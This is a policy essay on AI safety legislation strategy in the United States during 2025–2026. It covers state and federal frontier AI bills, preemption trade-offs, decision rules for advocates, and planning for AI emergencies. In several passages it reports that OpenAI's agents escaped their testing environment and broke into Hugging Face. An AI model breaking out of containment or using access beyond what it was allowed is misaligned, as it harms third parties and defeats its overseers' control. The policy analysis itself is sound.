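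Using the word "security" instead of "safety" probably helps with demands that conservatives already regard as security, such as tests for hacking and protection against theft. It helps less with compulsory audits, and it can make other demands harder to win, because officials who treat AI as a weapon may classify test results that outside researchers need, or refuse any limit that China does not also accept. Advocates could measure the effect of the name by showing Republican voters and congressional aides the same bill, calling it a safety bill for a random half and a security bill for the rest.

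## Should advocates accept a limited law now or wait for a better one?

Advocates seldom get the whole law they asked for. When a legislator offers them part of it, they must decide whether to support that part or hold out for the rest. This choice was easy for advocates in California in 2025 but harder for national groups in 2026, because Congress wanted something in return.

### What California lost and kept

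In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, and argued that a smaller model used in a risky setting might do as much harm. He also asked for more evidence. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

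| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | No |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
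| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

The surviving parts mostly produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes this as the law's purpose. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the evidence informs later rules. The parts that California dropped would have done more to change what companies do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms.

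Even so, accepting SB 53 looks like the right decision. It didn't replace a stronger California law, and other states remained free to go further. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and Illinois brought back the independent audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the Illinois vote shortly before June 2026. By then Mythos had alarmed officials across the country, so fear of new models may have helped the Illinois bill pass as much as California's example did.

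### The June bargain

In Congress, getting a federal AI law meant accepting preemption, which limits the laws states can pass. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a smaller version of it. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she had decided to act because of Mythos's hacking abilities. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill.

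The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Developers would also have had to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body that judges both whether a company's precautions are good enough and whether the company follows them. CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, would have licensed these bodies. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives CAISI's proposed budget as $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

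In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would have kept their laws on how people use AI and their general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability, and their attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text made no distinction between federalising a state law and preempting it.

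Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, made the most careful assessment of this exchange. Bullock called the draft's safety provisions the best yet proposed at the federal level and disagreed that they merely duplicated state law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety plans, which would have dealt with a plan like xAI's. It could also have licensed auditors and written rules on conflicts of interest. In Illinois, companies choose and pay their auditors under a law with only general standards, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least trouble to their clients.

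Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, because its preemption clause was too broad. Courts often look at what a state law does in practice, whatever it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Texas's ban on developing AI systems in order to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted. Bullock worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more dangerous and voters may demand more.

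The draft also had gaps that better wording could have closed. It protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. A company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's findings.

### The safety groups refuse

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading safety advocacy group, started running advertisements in Trahan's home state against preemption earlier that week, before the draft was public. Its president, Brad Carson, who also helps run Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control over AI, but said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

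Leicht objected to the advertisements more than to the refusal. The ads left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thinks two earlier decisions explain this campaign. The groups had bet that rising public concern and new state laws would bring them better offers, and they had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium, most of whose members would have rejected such a trade.

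### Better terms in July and November

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's main safety provisions. Its duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a verification organisation.

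The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power the June bargain had lacked. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could demand a hearing and go to court. Verification organisations would have to report such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

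Preemption became narrower but no longer had an end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" from states in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. Laws protecting children would survive. A court might have had to decide whether other existing state laws would too, because the word "new" might suggest that they would, but the summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53.

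Several critics changed their minds. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass. Encode, which had helped to write state AI laws, found it meaningfully better than the draft. All three statements come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its sponsor. It leaves out people who disliked the bill, so it can't be used to judge how many safety advocates changed their minds.

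ARI's position had changed little. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. It also objected that preemption would be permanent, that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation, and that, unless the government stepped in, developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release. The first objection is the strongest, because nobody would be checking the companies until the auditors were ready. AVERI, Brundage's auditing organisation, supported the bill's direction but made a similar point and proposed that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

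In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The safety groups asked for more in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. Their minimum terms were binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that states could exceed. Encode and Public Knowledge both signed the letter, although they had already supported a bill. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

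On November 19, two House proposals treated federal law as a floor for state laws. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and give the government emergency power over dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the act "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy saying that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Neither bill's full text was public by the end of the month.

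### Accept, refuse or regulate less

People who would accept a limited federal law argue that the government needs years to learn how to oversee AI companies, and should start before an emergency. Without a law, officials have to improvise. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticized officials mainly for using powers designed for other purposes and for giving the company no proper process, and less for the decision itself. The FRONTIER Act would have replaced such improvisation by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

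Supporters of a limited law also expect Congress to strengthen it later. Freitas-Groff's evidence on referendums gives reason to doubt this, because people tend to stop thinking about a subject once the vote is over. The June draft limited preemption to three years, which would have forced Congress to return to the subject. The sponsors gave up that valuable deadline when they made preemption narrower but permanent.

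People who would refuse a limited law point out that states pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does, so a weak federal law that blocks the states would replace a route that has worked with one that has not. They also think each new incident will strengthen their position. The argument about blocking states applies fully to the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on subjects it did not itself regulate. It is weaker against what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress removes a state's audit law only by providing a federal audit.

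Supporters of lighter regulation start from the cost of many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

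That estimate is weak evidence about frontier safety rules, which are a tiny part of state AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers only three states with such laws, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. A company that obeys one law has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. The argument would be stronger if ten states each required a different audit.

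Some people who favour light regulation supported the FRONTIER Act because it covered only a handful of companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised both this limit and the act's single federal standard. Safety advocates could accept the limit without giving up much, but a federal floor that states could exceed would remove the single standard.

### A rule for deciding

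The choice can be written as a comparison. Let *L* be the value of the law on offer, *B* the value of the better law after a discount for its later start, *S* the value of the state laws that survive if Congress passes nothing, and *p* the chance that the better law passes. Advocates should accept if:

*L* > *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

Suppose, using invented values, that the limited law on offer now is worth 40 and the better one 70. If either would be useful for only five years, and waiting uses up one of them, the better law loses a fifth of its value and is worth 56. If it fails to pass, the state laws remain, and they are worth 15. If *p* is the chance that the better law passes, waiting is worth 56*p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 + 41*p*. This exceeds 40 only if *p* is above 25 ÷ 41, or about 61%. An advocate who thinks the better law has a 50% chance of passing should therefore accept the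 limited one.

The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chance above which waiting wins |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| The better law is worth 90, or 72 after the discount | 44% |
| Waiting takes two years, so the better law is worth 42 | 93% |
| State laws are worth 30 | 38% |

On these values, waiting until 2029, when a Democrat might become president, is justified only if an advocate is almost certain of getting a better law or expects a far better one. The calculation slightly understates the case for waiting because it leaves out state laws, which would stay in effect in the meantime. Counting one year of those laws adds 3 to the value of the better outcome and lowers the first threshold from 61% to 57%.

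The last row of the table explains much of the argument over the June draft. *S* should include future state laws as well as existing ones. Someone who expects little more from the states might put it at 15, while Bullock expected much more. If *S* is above 40, advocates should refuse the federal law even if no better one ever comes, which was in effect Bullock's view in June. Narrowing the preemption clause then raised *L*, because more state laws would have survived alongside the federal one. A floor raises *L* further, since the federal law would replace only weaker state rules.

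Advocates can also make a counteroffer, an option the rule leaves out. This can work quickly when the sponsors have asked for comments, as it did in the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill. Bullock had said a clarifying amendment on preemption would win over most of the safety community and had listed the clauses that needed repair, which gave the sponsors more to work with than a flat refusal would have.

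### If the offer could not have passed

In June 2026, advocates' agreement would almost certainly not have been enough to pass the present law, although the rule assumes that it would. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or on the House floor. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry and labour groups among the opponents. Leicht liked the draft but thought it would probably never pass.

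Let *q* be the chance that the present law passes if safety groups support it, and assume that they can still wait for the better law if it fails. Supporting it then gains them only:

*q* × (*L* − value of waiting)

If the better law is worth 56 and has a 40% chance of passing, and the outcome without it is worth 15, then waiting is worth 0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 15, or 31.4. Passing a limited law worth 40 now is better by 8.6. But if the limited law has only a 5% chance of passing even with advocates' support, the expected gain shrinks to 0.43. Raising the better law's chance by one percentage point is worth 0.41, which is almost as much. So when an offer is likely to fail anyway, the effect of advocates' answer on later offers can matter more than the offer's own merits.

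That effect could help or hurt advocates. After a firm refusal, sponsors know that preemption loses them support, and they may offer better terms. The refusal may also discourage legislators who would otherwise have tried something new. Leicht fears the second outcome, in which politicians conclude that advocates will lecture anyone who proposes an unusual compromise and run ads against them.

The sponsors' later behaviour gives some reason to think the damage was small. All six members who released the June draft sponsored the July bill, and Trahan, the target of the advertisements, proposed the floor in November. But nobody can count the legislators who saw the advertisements and decided to avoid the subject. The July bill had no new sponsors on the day it was introduced, which is consistent with Leicht's worry.

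### The bet on waiting, as of December 2026

The groups that refused in June bet that they would get a better offer and that it would become law. The better offer has come. Within six months, the proposed preemption shrank from every state law on AI development to three areas of frontier safety, and then to only weaker state laws. The proposals also added a power for the government to stop a dangerous model.

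It is unclear how much of this the refusal achieved, and the terms might have improved without any advertisements. The sponsors credit comments from many groups, some of them friendly. OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment the week the FRONTIER Act appeared, and the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited the incident in supporting it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan proposed the floor two weeks after her party won the House.

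The second part of the bet is undecided, because Congress has passed no frontier safety law. So far, waiting has probably done little harm. The June draft was unlikely to pass, and even if Trump had signed it that summer, CAISI would have needed time to write its rules and license auditors, so few companies would have had a full audit by December. Refusing the June terms was therefore reasonable, though the advertisements were a needlessly hostile way to do it.

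Advocates will lose more by waiting in 2027. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the House, so a bill with a floor could well pass there. But even if all 56 Democratic senators voted for it, the bill would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. A floor would deny Republicans and the industry much of what they wanted from the bargain. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is close to the opposite. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can back a floor to protect her own state's powers, but the bill would need far more Republican support than one House member.

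The better law is therefore worth more than before but is still hard to pass. If it is worth 90, it would need a 44% chance of passing within the year to justify refusing a present law worth 40. That estimate looks too optimistic, given that about 60% of the issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study saw no change in four years. An advocate who values the state laws at 30 instead of 15 would need only a 24% chance, which is easier to defend but still high for a bill with no published text.

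Safety groups should therefore begin 2027 by asking for a floor, and settle for one-to-one preemption if a floor cannot get 60 votes in the Senate. Two conditions would remove most of the danger in such a deal. State audit and reporting laws should stay in force until the federal replacements are working, as AVERI proposed, and preemption should end after three years unless Congress renews it. Obernolte accepted a three-year limit in June, so he would find it hard to call one unreasonable.

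## How can a strategy be prepared for several political outcomes?

A plan to pass a federal law in 2027 needs at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature, and advocates may get neither. If they don't, an organisation that hired and raised money only for that outcome could have little useful to do by the summer. It could also lack finished bill text if the White House changed its mind in February and asked for it.

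*Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes three ways advocates can respond to a government that doesn't care much about AI safety. They can try to raise its interest, propose measures that also serve its existing aims, or prepare for a time when interest returns. The author, Whittlestone, advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

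### What each response takes for granted

Raising interest works only if better information would make influential people care more. Whittlestone calls this a reasonable assumption with limits. The effort is wasted on officials who understand the danger and still refuse to act, and an organisation can't count on the public becoming more worried as AI improves. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, though the figures don't show why.

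Advocates can take a government's level of interest in AI safety as fixed and propose measures it would want anyway because they serve its existing aims. Whittlestone suggests AI-assisted vaccine development, government teams that monitor AI capabilities, and preparation for emergencies. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, took a similar approach with the Trump administration, arguing that the US must be able to spot and respond to AI incidents if it is to lead in AI.

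Whittlestone insists that the overlap must be real. One way to check is to ask whether the official would still want the measure if they thought AI could never cause a catastrophe. A finance minister who wants to protect banks would still want to know which models can hack them. Advocacy is wasted if the government would have adopted the measure anyway, or if the version it wants leaves out the part that reduces the risk.

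Preparing for a better political moment helps only if that moment comes soon enough to matter and the work is still usable when it does. A bill written in 2024 might be out of date because it doesn't cover AI agents that break into other companies' systems, and the aide who promised to introduce it may have left.

Whittlestone would ideally like advocates to do all three at once, but admits that this requires coordination and that any single organisation is unlikely to manage it alone. Each group still has to decide what its own role should be and which of its plans could still work if politics changes.

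### Finding the assumption that could sink a plan

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, faced a similar problem when the Cold War ended. They had been helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, and the usual method of extending current trends no longer worked. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set out an alternative in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners take an existing plan, ask what must be true for it to work, and prepare for the possibility that some of those assumptions are false.

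Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, illustrates the method with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The planner goes through five steps:

1. List the assumptions, including unstated ones. The guest is free on Friday, the weather will be warm and the car will start.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan depends heavily on them, and vulnerable. The guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.
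3. Choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. A forecast of rain on Friday morning is one.
4. Take *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as having an unreliable car repaired.
5. Take *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

The same steps work for a campaign to pass the incident-reporting law in 2027. The table lists three assumptions that are nearly essential to the campaign.

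| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Republican senators will vote for the bill | No Republican has co-sponsored it by the end of March | Ask banks that AI agents have attacked to brief Republican offices | Adapt the bill for three state legislatures |
| Trump will sign it | The White House formally opposes the bill | Recruit national security officials to support it | Offer the reporting form to Trump's task force as a voluntary standard |
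| States can still pass such laws | A House or Senate committee approves a broad ban on state AI laws | Help governors explain what their states would lose | Write reporting duties into state contracts for AI |

Dewar and colleagues advise that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. A senator's statement that AI companies must be accountable would meet neither condition, because it is vague and easy to make without meaning it. Co-sponsoring a named bill is a better signpost. It should also have a deadline, because without one a campaign can keep believing that its Republican senator is about to co-sponsor.

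There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar recalls telling a manufacturing company in late 2000 that all its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. This surprised the head of planning, and markets turned down before the company had finished considering the alternative. But Dewar chose that example, and concedes that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count. The test in the 1993 report was whether planners found the method useful, which a popular but useless method could also pass. The case for using it in advocacy is that it takes an afternoon and can show that a plan depends on one senator.

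RAND later developed a more elaborate version, Robust Decision Making (RDM), which combines assumption-based planning with computer models that test a strategy against a great many possible futures (Lempert, 2019). This suits a water authority with a good model of rainfall better than it suits an advocacy group, because nobody has a comparably good model of how the Senate will act.

### Choosing when the odds are uncertain

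Assumption-based planning can strengthen a plan, but it doesn't determine which of several plans to choose. Suppose an organisation must commit its budget in 2027 to work whose benefits will mostly come after the 2028 presidential election. It can fund private briefings, a public campaign, or a combination of work in the states and bills drafted in advance. The invented scores below show how much each option would reduce risk if national politics were hostile to AI safety rules, divided over them or receptive to them.

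| | Hostile | Divided | Receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefings | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Public campaign | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Drafted bills and state work | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The organisation can reject the briefings without estimating any probabilities, because the briefings never do better than the bills and do worse when politics is hostile or receptive.

Choosing between the campaign and the bills is harder. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest *expected value*, its average score weighted by the chance of each outcome. If the chances are 20% hostile, 30% divided and 50% receptive, then:

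- campaign: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.4
- bills: 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.3
- briefings: 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.1

The campaign wins narrowly. An alternative rule, *minimax regret*, needs no probabilities. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) traces it to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. *Regret* is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same political conditions. In hostile politics, the bills score 4 and the campaign scores 1, so the campaign's regret is 3. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

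| Regret | Hostile | Divided | Receptive | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefings | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Public campaign | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Drafted bills and state work | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The bills are the better choice under minimax regret, but the campaign is better under expected value. Expected value gives the most weight to receptive politics, the most likely outcome, where the campaign leads by 2 points. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. It is based on the furthest each option could fall behind, which is 3 points for the campaign, in hostile politics, and 2 points for the bills.

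Expected value suits a funder who has some basis for the probabilities and makes many separate bets, so that good and bad luck tend to cancel out. In this example, if two percentage points move from receptive to hostile, making the chances 22%, 30% and 48%, the campaign and the bills have the same expected value. No forecaster can estimate the politics of 2029 that precisely. Minimax regret is more useful for a small organisation that can make only one large bet and would close if that bet failed badly.

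Climate economists use minimax regret for a similar reason, because they disagree about which model of the climate and economy is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 models. The rule favoured faster emissions cuts, so guarding against regret doesn't always mean doing less. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) contrasts minimax regret with the simpler rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which it describes as often too conservative.

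Minimax regret has serious faults of its own. It ignores probabilities, so it would give hostile politics the same weight even if the chance of it were 1%. Its answer can also change when somebody adds an option that nobody should choose. Suppose a consultant proposes spending the whole budget on one presidential candidate, which would score 0 in hostile or divided politics and 12 in receptive politics. This option's expected value is only 6.0, and its largest regret is 5, the second highest of the four options. But it raises the best possible score in receptive politics to 12, which increases the bills' largest regret from 2 to 4. The campaign's stays at 3, so the rule switches from the bills to the campaign, although nothing about either has changed.

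Dividing the budget can be better than choosing the single option that either rule recommends. If results are proportional to spending, putting 40% into the campaign and 60% into the bills gives scores of 2.8, 4.6 and 8.8. The expected value is 6.34, almost as high as the campaign's, and the largest regret falls to 1.2. But results may not be proportional. A campaign with 40% of the money it needs may be too small for anyone to notice, in which case most of that money is wasted.

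### One strong network or many separate groups?

Funders face the same choice on a larger scale. Leicht expects much new money for AI safety as frontier developers go public and their employees become rich. If it all goes to the few established groups, Leicht argues, the movement will depend on a single strategy, which could fail if state laws don't lead to a better federal one, if voters or legislators reject the movement's mostly left-of-centre alliance, or if opponents turn the "AI safety" label into a liability. Leicht would fund many organisations whose failures are *uncorrelated*, meaning that whatever ruins one is unlikely to ruin the others.

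The argument for concentrating money in one group is that a legislator who fears an expensive attack needs to know that somebody will pay for an equally expensive defence, and ten small groups can't promise that. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes the group's pledge that "no elected official will stand alone", which depends on having a large sum in one place.

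danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, argues that Public First could counter Leading the Future even with less money, because each extra dollar of political spending achieves less than the one before. This is a good case for building one strong counterweight. It is also a reason to stop adding to it at some point, since the next $50 million would buy less there than the first did. Leicht points to a New York House primary in which even $19 million failed to get a prominent safety advocate nominated, and adds that opponents can often disrupt a large, visible effort for a fraction of its cost.

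Whether uncorrelated bets are better depends on how many of them must succeed. They are much better when one success is enough. Suppose five groups each try to win over a different presidential candidate, and each has a 20% chance of success. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one candidate adopts the cause is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five succeed or fail together, it is 20%.

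Passing a federal law before 2029, however, requires support from both parties. Suppose one group has a 50% chance of winning the Republican votes needed and another has a 50% chance of winning the Democratic votes. Both succeed only 25% of the time if their efforts are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Having a different messenger for each party may still raise each group's own chance, but the groups should make their efforts less independent by offering both parties the same bill text.

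The new groups may also be less independent than they look. If most of their money comes from employees of two or three AI companies, a scandal or a fall in those companies' share prices would hurt all the groups at once. A funder who doesn't want the groups to fail together should look for ones with different sources of income and different allies. One committee should probably get enough money to make its promise of protection believable, and after that, new money should go to groups that can reach people the committee can't.

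### Can other governments serve as a hedge?

An organisation blocked in Washington can work in the states, the European Union, Britain or international bodies. Work in the states has the best record, with frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. State work is a good hedge against deadlock in Congress but a poor one against bad federal legislation, because a single preemption law could override all three states' laws.

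Foreign laws would survive that. Franklin (2026) argues that "middle powers" such as Britain and the EU countries should require any company operating in their territory to disclose its safety practices and report incidents. Companies that wanted access to those markets would have to comply, whatever the US government's position. Franklin also wants these governments to work with China on responding to incidents, and suggests that an American president after 2028 might accept rules that the other large countries had already adopted.

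Franklin admits that this relies on a lot of hope. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, gives reasons for doubt. The EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness, partly for fear of American retaliation. Britain's government promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment. China can't accept inspections that would expose its companies' models and training methods to outsiders, and most international institutions can't enforce an agreement.

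American pressure therefore makes failures in Washington, Brussels and London more alike than one would expect from separate jurisdictions. Foreign rules also have limited reach. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it would struggle to control one that an American company uses only internally. California is better placed to do that, because several of the main developers are based there. China's objection to inspections is less of an obstacle to an emergency hotline, which doesn't require anyone to hand over a model.

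A small organisation can't lobby properly in four places, but it could write one incident-reporting form and give it to local groups in Sacramento, Brussels and London. If two governments adopted it, companies would already be collecting the information when Congress next considered incident reporting, and would have less reason to complain about the cost.

### Measures that keep their value

Some measures are useful under almost any government, and the best evidence of this is that they survive a change of government. The British and American AI testing institutes survived because the new governments had uses for them, while Biden's order on AI was revoked. A team that measures how well AI models can hack is useful to officials who want to regulate AI, officials who want to sell it abroad and officials who mainly fear China.

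Officials could also support a common format for incident reports, rehearsals in which a government and a company practise shutting down a dangerous model, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA without sharing a view of superintelligence. DNA screening would help against engineered diseases whether or not AI had helped to design them.

Measures chosen for their broad appeal tend to leave powerful companies free to do what they already planned. For example, a testing team may find that a model is dangerous but have no power to delay its release. An organisation that supports only such measures will rarely see them fail, but it may never affect the largest risks. It should therefore treat them as a starting point and keep a more demanding bill ready.

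### Preparing for an AI disaster

Emergencies can make that more demanding bill possible. Wilkinson and colleagues compare earlier crises and conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries had the staff and legal powers to act quickly, and governments then agreed on stricter international rules for banks. Chatham House also cites the amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, that phases down greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft of the amendment years before it was politically possible.

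Many governments lack even basic powers to deal with an AI emergency. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises a September 2025 report by Whittlestone's think tank, which found that the British government lacked the legal powers it would need to intervene. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) criticises California for the same gap, since companies there must report a disaster but no agency can order them to stop. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, argues that cybersecurity plans are no substitute for AI emergency plans. If a chatbot teaches somebody to make a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a computer, so a cybersecurity plan would bring in people with the wrong expertise.

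Advocates need plans too. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* recommends that every AI organisation write detailed instructions for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and update them twice a year. People in the field who were asked what they would do typically said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The essay also warns that in an emergency people use whatever plan is at hand, including a bad one. In the months after September 11, 2001, American officials put existing proposals for intelligence reform into law but also turned to an existing enemy, Iraq.

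These ideas were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several people told the checklist's author that this kind of planning had helped them respond. Legislators also acted quickly. By July 23, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, had reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security would hold that power, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*.

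A bill was ready within days, but it did not lead to a law. In September, OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules, including outside assessment and tests before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents on September 30, more than two months after the break-in. Senators were still divided over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

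gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, argues that advocates have enough proposals and lack the relationships with congressional staff to get them heard quickly. That is part of the explanation, but better relationships with staff would not have removed the Speaker's opposition. Advocates could have prepared in two other ways. They could have agreed beforehand which of several competing bills to support, and they could have looked for action that needed no vote. One non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did the latter by suing OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. It asked for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, which OpenAI called completely without merit.

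It is sensible to prepare for a disaster without relying on one. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* argues that the useful kind of disaster may never happen. Safeguards may prevent most small harms, so that the first serious one comes from a determined group and is enormous. Job losses may build up too gradually to cause alarm. Investigators may take months to discover that AI helped with a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and by then politicians may have moved on. Or the shock may concern something else, such as a faked video that causes a market panic, and lead governments only to pass a law on deepfakes. Leicht compares relying on a disaster to relying on the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France strengthened in the 1930s as Germany grew more threatening. German forces went around them in 1940.

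*Warning shots for AI existential risk* reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether likely disasters would be sudden, surprising, clearly caused by AI and apt to turn people against further development. A pandemic would be frightening, but its origin might stay in dispute for years, and governments would want more AI to help find a vaccine. Covid killed at least 15 million people and led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any earlier disaster would involve a weaker AI, and people could dismiss it as a different problem.

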